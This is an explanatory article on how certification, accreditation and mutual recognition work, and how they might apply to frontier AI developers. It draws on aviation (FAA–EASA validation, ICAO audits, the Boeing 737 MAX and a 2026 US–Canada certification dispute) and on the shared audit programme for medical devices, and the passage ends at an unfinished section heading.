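# International accreditation and certification of AI developers and auditors

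## What do certification, accreditation and mutual recognition mean?

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Accreditation is a formal finding that a body which tests, inspects, audits or certifies is competent and impartial. Under mutual recognition, each side agrees to accept the other's certificates, audits or inspections within a stated scope. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and medicines use such arrangements to avoid repeating the same examination of a design or factory in every country that buys the product. Proposals to certify AI developers internationally, or to accredit the auditors who check them, borrow from those older arrangements. These proposals mostly concern frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable.

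### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for any check, by test, inspection or audit, of whether something meets stated requirements. Its vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts checks by who performs them. Makers perform first-party checks on their own products. Customers, or others with an interest in using the product, perform second-party checks. Someone independent of the maker, with no such interest, performs third-party checks.

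A check of an AI product by a consultant working on the developer's behalf and under its control is still a first-party check, as is one by an investor in the product. Anyone who wants to call an outside evaluation of an AI model "third-party" would therefore have to look at the contract first. Regulators count as second parties because they act for the people who use the product. ISO and IEC have no term for a second party's statement of conformity, so in their vocabulary a regulator's approval is not certification. Ordinary usage is looser. Aviation authorities, for example, call their approval of an aircraft design a type certificate.

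Tests, inspections and audits produce evidence, which someone then has to review before deciding whether the product meets the requirements and issuing a statement. That statement is called a supplier's declaration if it comes from the maker and a certificate if it comes from a third party. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) consider a declaration suitable where failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where there is a way to take bad products off the market. Frontier AI does poorly on at least two of these criteria, because the possible harm is large and nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work).

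Deciding how much independence is enough remains a matter of judgement. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) tells US agencies to choose a "confidence point" by weighing the risk of a failure against the cost to everyone of demonstrating conformity. It adds that no one can calculate this point as a number.

A licence is the state's permission to do what the law otherwise forbids, whereas a certificate is a finding that someone meets a set of requirements. A government can refuse a licence to any developer without a certificate. It can also license developers with no outside check, and a certificate can exist without any legal force. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between audits required by statute and voluntary ones, and report that Japan had no statutory audit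 specific to AI at the time. An AI system could still come under a statutory audit if a company used it in preparing its financial statements.

### What a certificate can cover

A certificate may concern a product, a management system, a person or an organisation, and readers easily take one for another.

Product certificates are the most familiar kind. The US ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances depends on them. In 2020, Malta launched a programme that certifies an AI system for one particular use. In most cases, it requires a software "harness" to contain specified failures and a log stored on Maltese territory. No developer had applied by the time *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the programme.

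A management system is the way an organisation runs its connected parts to reach its objectives. The best-known standard for certifying one is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. A factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has satisfied an auditor about its procedures, but the certificate does not cover the factory's goods. In the same way, a certificate for an AI developer's management system would not cover its models.

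Certificates for people certify knowledge or skill, such as those awarded for passing a food safety exam. Certificates for organisations cover a company's conduct more broadly, as in Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme for computer security. They are often hard to distinguish from management-system certificates.

Cihon and colleagues looked at seven AI programmes and proposals and rated each type of certification. They rated certificates for individuals lowest, partly because methods in AI safety and fairness change so fast that a holder's knowledge is soon out of date. Certificates for organisations did well on accuracy because auditors already have methods for examining companies. The paper rates the accuracy of third-party certificates for AI systems as "medium" in the text but "high" in the table. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and several of the programmes had not started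 operating, so the ranking is weak evidence. The researchers also found no programme that certified how a developer manages its processes.

### When one country accepts another's work

"Mutual recognition" can mean accepting foreign testing and certification results or accepting a foreign regulator's decisions. In the trade agreements that the European Commission describes, each side accepts results from testing and certification bodies that the other side has designated, and those bodies check products against the importing side's rules. An Australian laboratory, for example, can test a product to EU requirements, and neither side has to change its law. Regulators can also accept a foreign regulator's decision outright, which requires them to trust the foreign rules as well as the testing. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical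 Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), advises regulators to do this only on evidence that the foreign requirements are sufficient to meet their own.

Governments make mutual recognition *agreements*, while accreditors and certifiers make mutual recognition *arrangements* among themselves. The arrangements do not on their own oblige any regulator to accept anything.

Reliance is a looser commitment, in which a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. For instance, Singapore's device regulator offers a shorter review to devices that certain foreign regulators have already approved, but it can still ask for more information or refuse approval. IMDRF treats recognition as the type of reliance that involves little or no further review, so the two terms overlap in practice.

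### One certificate, followed up the chain

Suppose an AI developer called Larkspur wants a certificate that regulators abroad will accept. The relevant standard requires developers to test every new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, record the results, and give a named officer the power to stop a release. The example is invented, but the links between the standard, the certificate and acceptance abroad are typical.

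1. A standards committee writes the requirements. Its members vouch for the text as sensible practice. They know nothing about Larkspur.
2. An auditor, Penhale, reads Larkspur's records, interviews its staff, repeats some of the tests and issues the certificate. Penhale vouches that Larkspur met the requirements, within the stated scope, on the evidence Penhale saw. ISO and IEC note that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.
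3. The national accreditor examines Penhale's competence, procedures and impartiality. It vouches for Penhale as an auditor of this kind of thing. It has not examined Larkspur.
4. Accreditors from other countries examine the national accreditor, a process called peer evaluation. They vouch that it follows the international rules for accreditors.
5. A regulator in an importing country decides whether Larkspur's certificate satisfies its own law. It vouches to its own public for that decision and for nothing further back.

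There is no higher accreditor above the fourth link. Accreditors declare their own compliance with the rules, and others trust the declaration because fellow accreditors have judged it. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run the worldwide arrangement through which accreditors recognise one another's work, according to the International Accreditation Forum's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). The Forum was one of the two bodies that merged into the new organisation. UKAS, the British accreditor, states the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This is still an aim, and the new organisation is still advising regulators to prepare to cite its arrangement in their laws.

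In their guidance for agencies, Carnahan and Phelps list what a regulator assumes when it relies on someone else's certificate: that the certifier is competent, that whoever supplied the test results is competent, that the standard is fit for the purpose, and that the method can determine whether the product conforms. Accreditation and peer evaluation give good grounds for the first two assumptions but much weaker grounds for the last two. Every auditor and accreditor in Larkspur's chain could do their work without error even if the cyberattack test they relied on missed important attacks.

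### Why certificates exist, and two ways they fail

A maker knows things about its product that buyers and regulators cannot see. Medicines are the standard example. WHO's *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products* justifies regulators' role on the ground that users usually cannot judge a product's quality. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and Cihon and colleagues base their case for AI certification on it. The gap makes it hard to choose a good supplier and to tell afterwards whether the supplier is keeping its promises.

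They distinguish two kinds of hidden fact. Outsiders can discover "credence attributes", such as whether an AI system is biased or can withstand rare threats, but only through repeated observation or at great cost. They cannot discover "Potemkin attributes", such as how a company made a system or how rigorously it tested it before release, through any amount of outside observation. Much of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier developer is of the second kind, including the tests the company ran but did not publish, the warnings staff raised, and how well the company guards the model's weights.

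A certifier deals with this by inspecting the company and reporting a short verdict to people who cannot inspect it themselves. The prospect of inspection also changes behaviour, because companies can get credit for being careful and risk exposure if they are careless. Cihon and colleagues draw several conditions for this from management research. Assessors should be independent, check continuously, and gather their own evidence instead of relying on what the applicant hands over. Failing should have serious consequences. But the process can't be so burdensome that good companies decline to take part, which constrains any voluntary scheme.

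The paper cites studies in which firms certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, were more likely to have the standard's practices in place, and firms with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations, and part of the apparent benefit may come from which firms sign up. Some studies also found that firms with higher revenues implement certification more fully because they can afford to.

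Certification can fail in two ways, which Cihon and colleagues call decoupling. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, the company has the certificate but does not carry out the certified practice. For example, Larkspur's officer might have the formal power to stop a release, while everyone at the company knows that using it would end the officer's career. The familiar AI version is "ethics washing", in which a company announces principles but does not follow them.

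In *means-ends decoupling* the company does everything the standard asks and the standard does not achieve its goal. The paper traces this to a poor understanding of what causes the problem, and describes three forms:

- Uniform rules may not fit the case or the time. A rule that tells developers to use a particular dataset because it represents the population well becomes a handicap once a better dataset appears.
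- A narrow rule may fix one harm and worsen another, as when a performance requirement drives up energy use.
- Rigid rules may stop a company from adopting a better solution of its own.

The accreditors and peer evaluators above the auditor help mainly with the first failure. An accreditor can catch an auditor who issues certificates without checking. It has no particular reason to notice that the requirements are the wrong ones, and peer evaluators, who are a step further away, have even less. Whoever writes and revises the standard has to fix means-ends decoupling. For AI, Cihon and colleagues recommend regular expert review of the criteria, or a sunset clause that ends the scheme if nobody updates them. They also recommend putting more emphasis on matters that last, such as training developers in ethics, than on technical details.

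### The border problem in AI

A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, host frontier developers, while people in nearly every country use their models. For most regulators, then, the information they lack is held abroad. The records, staff and unreleased models are in another country's jurisdiction, where foreign inspectors have no right of entry. Each country could require its own audit as a condition of market access, but dozens of audits of the same few companies would be wasteful, and a small country's threat to shut out a popular model may not be very believable.

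Carnahan and Phelps explain that members of the World Trade Organization commit to accepting foreign conformity assessment results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance. The EU AI Act allows results from an assessor outside the EU to be accepted only if the assessor meets the Act's requirements and the EU has concluded an agreement that covers the assessor.

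Such agreements suit partners that each make and test products. A country with no frontier developer, and perhaps no AI auditor, has little for the other side to recognise. Most countries can probably, realistically, only rely one-way on work done elsewhere, which makes the quality of that work and some means of checking it from a distance especially important. Governments have also talked of making their AI rules "interoperable", which Ema and colleagues distinguish from mutual recognition. Interoperable frameworks can coexist and share terms and concepts without committing anyone to accept a foreign certificate.

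An international body could take a role at more than one point in Larkspur's chain. If it certified developers, it would be doing Penhale's job. It would need staff who can test frontier models and access to commercial and sometimes security-sensitive secrets, and it would be accountable for each verdict. If it accredited auditors, it would be doing the national accreditor's job, which needs fewer people inside the laboratories and probably less access to information that governments and companies want to keep secret. However, its approval of Penhale would give a foreign regulator no direct evidence about Larkspur. Some proposals would instead certify a state's whole system of oversight. ISO and IEC separate certification from accreditation by definition, excluding accreditation from the work of bodies that test, inspect or certify. A body that both certified developers and accredited auditors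 would be assessing its own competitors, or itself.

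## How do aviation regulators accept one another's certificates?

In aviation, national authorities certify aircraft designs and airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, writes minimum standards and audits the national authorities, but it does not certify aircraft. Before a buyer can register a foreign-designed aircraft at home, the buyer's own authority has to approve the design. An agreement between the two countries' authorities usually determines how much of the original examination the buyer's authority repeats.

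### The duty to recognise a certificate

The duty to recognise foreign certificates comes from the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded ICAO (FCDO, 1953). Article 31 requires every aircraft on international flights to have a certificate of airworthiness that its state of registration has issued or accepted. Under Article 33, other states must recognise that certificate, provided the requirements for it are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. A French-registered airliner can therefore land in New York without American regulators examining its design, as long as France's requirements meet those standards.

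A state can depart from a standard without anyone's approval if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks a different rule is necessary. Article 38 requires the state to notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has just amended the standard, and ICAO's Council then tells every other state.

Under the next two articles, if an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it, its certificate must carry a complete list of the shortcomings. The home state can still let the aircraft fly domestically, but the aircraft needs permission from each foreign state it enters, and a state that imports it may refuse to register it.

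Article 33 covers only the certificate issued to an individual aircraft by the state where it is registered. It does not oblige the United States to let an American airline buy the same model and put it on the American register. The US authority must first approve the design by issuing a type certificate, and states have mostly settled the terms for such approvals in bilateral agreements.

ICAO's powers are modest. The Convention requires ICAO's Council to adopt standards, to report infractions to member states, and to report to the Assembly when a state fails to act on an infraction. ICAO describes its current airworthiness work as developing standards and guidance.

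### One jet, two approvals

The Gulfstream G800 is a long-range business jet designed by an American company, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying it first. The FAA starts such a project by setting the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. If the design has a novel feature that the ordinary rules don't cover, the FAA writes a special condition for it. The manufacturer then uses tests and analysis to show that the design complies, and the FAA or its delegate decides whether the evidence for each requirement is good enough. If it is, the FAA issues the type certificate.

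To sell the jet to European owners, Gulfstream also needed the approval of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Regulators call this validation, meaning one authority's approval of a design that another authority certifies. The FAA and EASA set out the rules in their *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. Revision 7 took effect in November 2023. The FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page lists one amendment since then, from June 2025, which did not change the steps for validating a new design.

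Under these procedures, each side must treat the other's certification as if it had been made under its own law, even though the two sets of rules differ. The FAA checks an American design against American requirements and then assures EASA that it also meets the European ones. If the two agencies interpret a rule differently, the interpretation of the agency that wrote it prevails.

For a new jet, validation goes roughly like this:

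1. The maker applies through the FAA, which confirms that the design is eligible and classifies the project as "Basic" or "Non-Basic". A new jet is always Non-Basic.
2. The FAA sends EASA a package. It includes the European rules that should apply, the proposed ways of showing compliance, every exemption and special condition, the issues that the FAA raised during its own review, and a brief description of anything novel or unusual in the design.
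3. EASA acknowledges the application within ten working days and has thirty to ask for missing information.
4. EASA picks the matters it wants to examine and puts them in a work plan, which the FAA and the maker help to refine. EASA can also decide from the application alone that it needs no further involvement.
5. The FAA states that the design complies with EASA's requirements, and EASA issues its own certificate.

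A manufacturer can ask EASA for validation after the FAA has certified an aircraft, or apply to both at the start. Waiting is riskier, since EASA may want a design change or a new test that nobody considered during the FAA's review. Working in parallel lets the agencies agree on one set of requirements, and either can make findings on behalf of both. The FAA and EASA both certified the G800 in April 2025, which suggests they worked on it in parallel.

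### What the second authority re-examines

EASA repeats none of the certification work for most of the FAA approvals it receives, and only part of it for the rest. The FAA and EASA procedures provide three routes to acceptance, which work the same way in both directions.

| Route | What takes it | What the second authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, repair data, equipment built to a common minimum standard, routine larger changes that need no new certificate | Nothing. The home authority's approval counts in both places |
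| Streamlined validation | Routine changes that need a new or revised certificate, and most new piston engines and propellers | Issues its own certificate within 15 working days (20 for a new type) with no technical review |
| Technical validation | New aircraft and jet engines, and changes that raise a listed concern | Examines the listed concerns, then issues its own certificate |

The listed concerns determine how much the second authority actually checks. A major change to a certified aircraft goes to technical validation if it involves technology that is new to the second authority as an organisation, not just to the project team. It also goes there if it uses familiar technology in a way that makes the usual assumptions doubtful, if the maker wants to show compliance by a new method, or if either authority has waived a rule or written a special one. The same applies if the change affects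 a safety order that the second authority issued on its own initiative.

Each authority also keeps a list of Safety Emphasis Items, topics it wants to examine whenever they come up. EASA's *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* includes multicore processors and the classification of runway-excursion hazards. The revision notes to FAA's *Safety Emphasis Item (SEI) List for Import of European State of Design* mention human factors and "dissimilarity" in critical systems, which means building a backup differently from the primary system so that one flaw can't disable both. EASA updates its list in response to in-service experience, so an accident can change what it examines in later reviews.

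This is a sensible use of scarce engineers, but the home authority decides how each application is classified. If EASA thinks the FAA has wrongly called a change Basic, it can mark the file for later discussion, but it has to process the application as the FAA classified it. That discussion happens through sampling, in which each authority checks the paperwork for a selection of the other's approvals at its own offices. It does this at least once a year for approvals it accepted without review. The agencies agreed that the results should not call an issued certificate into question unless they reveal an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules.

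The procedures also set an explicit goal of reducing the second authority's involvement, and the two agencies review figures on it every year. They count projects, working hours, test-flight hours, new issue papers, and the time from application to approval. None of these figures counts the problems that a second examination caught, so an agency reviewing them would see how much work it had saved by examining less but learn very little about what it had missed.

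### How ICAO audits states

Agreements of this kind suit authorities with long experience of each other's certifications, such as the FAA and EASA. Most pairs of states lack that experience, and their main shared evidence is ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which began mandatory audits in 1999. The auditors examine a state's ability to oversee aviation, rather than the safety of particular aircraft or airlines.

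They look for eight "critical elements" of oversight:

1. a basic aviation law;
2. detailed operating regulations under it;
3. an authority with the powers and money to do its job;
4. qualified technical staff;
5. guidance, tools and safety-critical information for those staff;
6. a working process for licensing and certifying people, airlines, aircraft and airports;
7. continuing surveillance of whoever holds a licence or certificate;
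8. a process for getting safety problems fixed.

Elements one to five are things a state sets up. The rest concern whether it uses them, and a state can have good laws on paper and hardly any inspectors in the field. The auditors work through several hundred standard questions, spread over areas such as pilot licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness and accident investigation. For each one they ask for evidence and mark the answer satisfactory or not. The state's "effective implementation" score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer:

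effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO publishes scores by country, and the world average score has been around 70 per cent in recent years. A score helps identify which part of a state's system is weak, but it is a crude measure of danger because a missing guidance document can lower it as much as a missing inspection, and years may pass between full audits.

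ICAO has a separate finding for urgent problems, the "significant safety concern". It applies when a state lets someone keep using a licence or certificate without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. A typical case would be an authority that has certified airlines without properly checking them. ICAO tells all its members and, if the state does not resolve the concern, the public. ICAO does not ban anyone itself but leaves its members to decide how to respond.

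### Sanctions that states apply themselves

The FAA has run its own assessments of foreign authorities since 1992. It judges whether each authority meets ICAO's standards for pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and it puts the whole country in Category 1 if the authority meets them or Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but can't add new ones. US airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight codes.

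Mexico is a good example because so many people fly between it and the United States. The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021, found that it fell short of ICAO standards in several areas, and moved Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States just as travel was recovering from the pandemic, while US airlines could still add flights to Mexico. Delta also had to take its code off flights operated by its partner Aeromexico. Mexico amended its civil aviation law and worked through the findings with FAA help, and the FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade.

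The penalty fell on airlines, which had no power to hire inspectors or change the law. This may be why the system works, even though it looks unfair, because the airlines had every reason to press their own government to fix the problem. The system works only for a country whose market others badly want to enter. It also gives an advantage to that country's own airlines, so other governments have to trust that the FAA's reasons are technical. The FAA makes this easier by using ICAO standards instead of its own. This also fits Article 33, which makes the duty of recognition depend on the same minimum standards.

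The European Union uses an air safety list, which the European Commission has published since 2006 with advice from member states' experts. Through the list, the Commission can ban one airline, restrict an airline to certain aircraft, or ban every airline that a particular state oversees. In July 2007 the EU banned all Indonesian airlines, and it did not clear the last of them until June 2018.

Assessments of a country's aviation safety don't always agree. ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand in June 2015. That December, the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2, while the EU reviewed the Thai airlines and left them off its list of banned airlines. The two results are compatible because the EU was deciding which airlines should fly to Europe, while the FAA was rating the authority that oversees them. But a passenger, or a small country hoping to follow someone else's rating,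 would have had trouble knowing which to use.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

ICAO's audits and the national ratings mostly deal with weak authorities, but the worst recent failure began in a strong one, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The United States had scored well above the world average in its ICAO audit, and authorities almost everywhere relied on FAA certificates.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it delegates. Under Organization Designation Authorization, employees of the manufacturer make findings on the FAA's behalf. Europe has a comparable system of approved design organisations, and the FAA and EASA procedures commit each side to recognising the other's system. When EASA accepts an American finding, the person who made it may well work for the company that designed the aircraft.

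The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines that affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and automatically pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser each time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know about this increase. In a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

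The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 on board. In both cases, a false sensor reading had repeatedly set off MCAS, and the pilots couldn't overcome it.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the certification later in 2019. It found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete, integrated function in its certification documents. The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. An authority needs to know what is new and dangerous in a design to decide sensibly what to delegate, and the FAA depended on Boeing for that knowledge.

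EASA was one step further from the maker than the FAA was, and today's procedures probably would not have helped it. A change as large as the MAX would certainly go to technical validation. But EASA then limits its review to the concerns raised in the application, which relies on what the home authority and the maker describe as novel. If the maker has played down a feature to the FAA, EASA will probably receive a brief description that understates it too.

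#### Who grounded it, and in what order

When a safety problem appears, the authority that certified the design normally acts first and others follow. In March 2019 this order was nearly reversed for the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, while the FAA told other authorities that it saw no basis yet for doing so. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and then EASA suspended MAX flights. Canada followed on 13 March, citing new satellite data on the flight path, and the United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

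The first authorities to ground the MAX relied mostly on two similar crashes of a new model within five months, which they judged to be enough. They had no better engineering evidence than the authorities that waited. They did not need access to Boeing's files to make this decision, and each had kept the power to make it. EASA's ban also covered foreign airlines flying the MAX into Europe while the FAA still considered the aircraft airworthy, which is hard to reconcile with Article 33.

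#### Separate reviews before its return

The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX on 18 November 2020. Before the accidents, most authorities would have followed within days. Brazil's did so a week later, but others did their own work first. EASA insisted on an independent design review that went beyond MCAS, and its own pilots flew test flights in Vancouver in September 2020. Canada let the aircraft back into service on 20 January 2021, and EASA followed on 27 January. China approved it in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

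The extra reviews produced some differences. Canada and EASA both allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, because the constant shaking of the control column had added to the confusion in the accidents. EASA also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches and got Boeing to agree to develop a further check on the sensor readings. These changes were modest compared with the FAA's own list of changes. It is hard to say how much the extra reviews improved safety. They probably did more for public confidence, because by then an FAA approval alone would not have reassured many passengers.

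In December 2020 the US Congress tightened the law on delegation. Among other things, the FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside large manufacturers, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The US agreement with Europe changed less. Aviation Today (2017) described the agreement's sixth revision as the latest effort to cut duplicated work, and the revision now in force has the same aim and still provides for the recognition of delegated findings.

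Practice may have changed more than the written rules. According to a blog post from the training company Sassofia (2026), validation was heading towards very low involvement before the accidents, but EASA now looks much harder at new Boeing aircraft such as the 777X, particularly at flight controls, avionics and human factors. This is a commercial trainer's summary, not EASA's own account. It is plausible, though, and the procedures allow such scrutiny because a new type always goes to technical validation.

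### The 2026 threat to "decertify" Canadian aircraft

The United States and Canada fell out over certificates in 2026, though nobody alleged deception or an unsafe design. On 29 January President Donald Trump posted that he was "hereby decertifying" the Global Express business jets of Bombardier, Canada's largest aircraft maker, and all other Canadian-made aircraft. McMillin reported in *Trump Says He Is ‘Decertifying’ Bombardier Aircraft In U.S.* that the measure would last until Canada certified four Gulfstream models, the G500, G600, G700 and G800. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump presented it as retaliation for Canada's refusal to certify the jets and threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian aircraft.

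The FAA, not the president, issues and revokes aircraft certificates, and under existing rules it can apparently revoke one only for safety reasons, not economic ones. ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft* noted that Trump had "no direct legal mandate" to decertify the aircraft. Still, federal agencies had sometimes carried out declarations of his that looked equally doubtful at first.

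The threat was also odd because revoking the US design approval would have hurt American owners first. About 150 Global Express jets were on the American register, with 115 operators, and some 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft of all types, including regional airliners, were in service in the United States. A Canadian-registered Bombardier jet visiting New York would still have had its Canadian certificate, which Article 33 obliges the United States to recognise.

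According to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Approves Some Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026), Canada issued type certificates for the G500 and G600 on 15 February, 17 days after the post. It later approved the others. Neither the decertification nor the tariff took effect, as Ryan (2026) noted in *Trump Threatens Bombardier Sales Ban*.

Trump claimed in August that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream jets for ten years because it wanted the whole market for Bombardier. The ten years can't be right for these models, as the FAA itself certified the oldest of them, the G500, only in 2018. In The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026), John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, attributed the delay to Canada's rigorous certification process. That is a reasonable explanation, but one academic's opinion doesn't settle the matter. More than seven years is a long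 time to wait for approval of a jet that was already flying elsewhere, and the timing of the February certificates suggests that the threat had some effect. The technical work may have been nearly finished, in which case the pressure only brought approval forward, or Canada may have dropped questions it would otherwise have pursued. Outsiders can't tell which, and that uncertainty is itself damaging because the value of a Canadian certificate depends on people believing that engineers decided when to issue it.

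The dispute resumed in September, after trade talks had collapsed. Trump announced that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States unless it built aircraft there. The White House did not immediately explain how the ban would work, and the FAA had already approved the jets. Later that month the administration banned imports of some Canadian drinks, motorcycles and dairy products but took no action against Bombardier.

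Shepardson and Lampert (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing US jobs*, that the president had backed down. Bombardier employs 1,500 people in Wichita, Kansas, where a Republican senator was facing a difficult re-election, and Kansas lawmakers had called the White House. Trump said he had always thought of Bombardier as a Canadian company and had now learned that it had a presence in Kansas. In that account, Bombardier kept access to its largest market because of the jobs and the senator's race, and the recognition agreements played no visible part.

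## How do medical device regulators share audits?

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets a medical device maker have one audit that counts in up to five countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Private companies carry out the audits. The five regulators jointly decide which companies may do so, and each regulator uses the reports under its own law. Auditors examine how the maker designs, produces and monitors its devices but don't approve the devices themselves, so each country still decides whether a device may go on sale.

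The European Union gives private auditors much more power. To sell any but the lowest-risk devices, a maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates to assess products before sale. No regulator has to approve the device as well.

### Who takes part in MDSAP

Before MDSAP, a company selling in several countries might have had to host a separate inspection for each. *Improving access to new diagnostics through harmonised regulation* put the cost of one audit at up to $200,000, citing only a personal communication. Regulators also had trouble keeping up, and Brazil's regulator reported a backlog of over 1,000 products in 2012. That year IMDRF, the forum of device regulators, set up a group to design a shared audit. A pilot ran from 2014 to 2016, and the permanent programme began in 2017.

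The five founding regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), govern MDSAP through a council that decides by consensus. FDA's *MDSAP Roles and Responsibilities* (2024) sets out two lower levels at which other regulators can join, affiliate and observer. Affiliates use the audit reports but have no say in the programme. Observers can attend most council meetings and help assess the auditors. A regulator needs at least three years as an affiliate and two as an observer before it can apply for the council. It must also sign confidentiality agreements with every member, and it should have two full-time staff available to assess auditors.

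According to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, the EU, Britain, Singapore and the World Health Organization are observers, and the affiliates include Kenya, Mexico and South Korea. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026), published after the programme's annual forum in June, reported that Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in joining the council.

The affiliate level is a useful precedent for AI, where most countries would be using audits of companies based elsewhere. Affiliates are in a fairly weak position, though. They can see which factories take part and when an auditor last visited, but they can't access the shared database of reports and have to ask the manufacturer for a copy.

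### How regulators check the auditors

MDSAP calls its auditors "auditing organisations". Many also work as certifiers or notified bodies under other schemes. A company that wants to become one goes through these steps:

1. The regulators review its application and documents.
2. They visit its offices to assess its procedures, impartiality and staff. If the company passes, they authorise it to start auditing.
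3. They watch it carry out three audits of manufacturers. They may not coach the auditors or point out faults, and their conclusions concern the auditors only.
4. They recognise the company, which makes its audits usable by all five regulators.
5. They reassess it every year and watch further audits as part of a four-year cycle.

This resembles accreditation, but the regulators do it themselves. They start from the international standard for bodies that certify management systems and add their own requirements on competence and independence. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) gives a reason not to rely on the accreditors' arrangement: device regulators had no official status in the International Accreditation Forum and could not revise its documents to suit their needs. Governments that want to rely on AI auditors may face the same choice between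 using the existing accreditors and building a system they control.

The programme gives regulators a lot of coverage for their effort. In mid-2025 it had 15 auditing organisations and 7,357 active sites, or roughly 500 sites for each organisation, and the auditors had carried out 31,426 audits in 82 countries since January 2018. The FDA counted 7,646 active sites in regulators' slides from a March 2026 workshop, collected with Ishibashi's *Using MDSAP in reliance* (2026). The programme had only 229 sites in early 2017, according to a speech by the FDA's Mark Abdoo.

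The auditing organisation DQS reported from the 2025 forum that the regulators would reopen applications to new auditors that July. The regulators also planned to have auditors contribute to the programme's costs, and introduced remote and partly remote audits after a pilot.

### What happens in an audit

The manufacturer chooses and pays an auditing organisation, which creates a conflict of interest that also matters for AI auditors. The manufacturer can't object to the individual auditor assigned, although other certification schemes usually allow such objections.

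Each three-year cycle starts with a full audit, followed by partial audits one and two years later. The auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices, and against the extra rules of each participating country where it sells its devices. The audit covers areas including management, design, production, purchasing, complaint handling and whether the company reports injuries to the authorities on time.

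Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5, using a formula that an earlier group of regulators published in 2012:

grade = starting grade + 1 for a repeated fault + 1 for having no written procedure + 1 for releasing faulty devices, up to a maximum of 5

The starting grade is 1 if the fault affects the product only indirectly, like a gap in training records, and 3 if it affects design or production directly. A company that has never tested whether its sterilisation process works would start at grade 3. The grade rises to 4 if the company also has no written procedure for such tests, and then to 5 if unsterile devices have left the factory.

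The company has 15 days to explain the cause of each fault and propose a remedy. It has 30 days from the end of the audit to show that it has fixed any grade 4 or 5 fault, and the auditor has 45 days to send the full report to the regulators. But an auditor who finds a grade 5 fault, more than two grade 4 faults, fraud or a threat to public health must warn the regulators within five working days.

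The grades make it easier for a regulator to act on an audit it didn't attend. South Korea's regulator, for example, waives its own factory visit when a manufacturer submits an MDSAP report, unless the report contains a grade 5 fault or at least two grade 4 faults. A foreign regulator could use an AI audit in much the same way if auditors agreed on a grading scale, but the auditors would first need to agree on which faults in a developer's safety work directly affect the model.

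MDSAP can't order an auditor to redo a poor audit. A regulator that doubts a report can refuse to use it, ask for a special audit or send its own inspectors. If the regulators stop recognizing an auditor, its clients have to hire another one, but their products normally stay on the market.

### What each regulator does with the report

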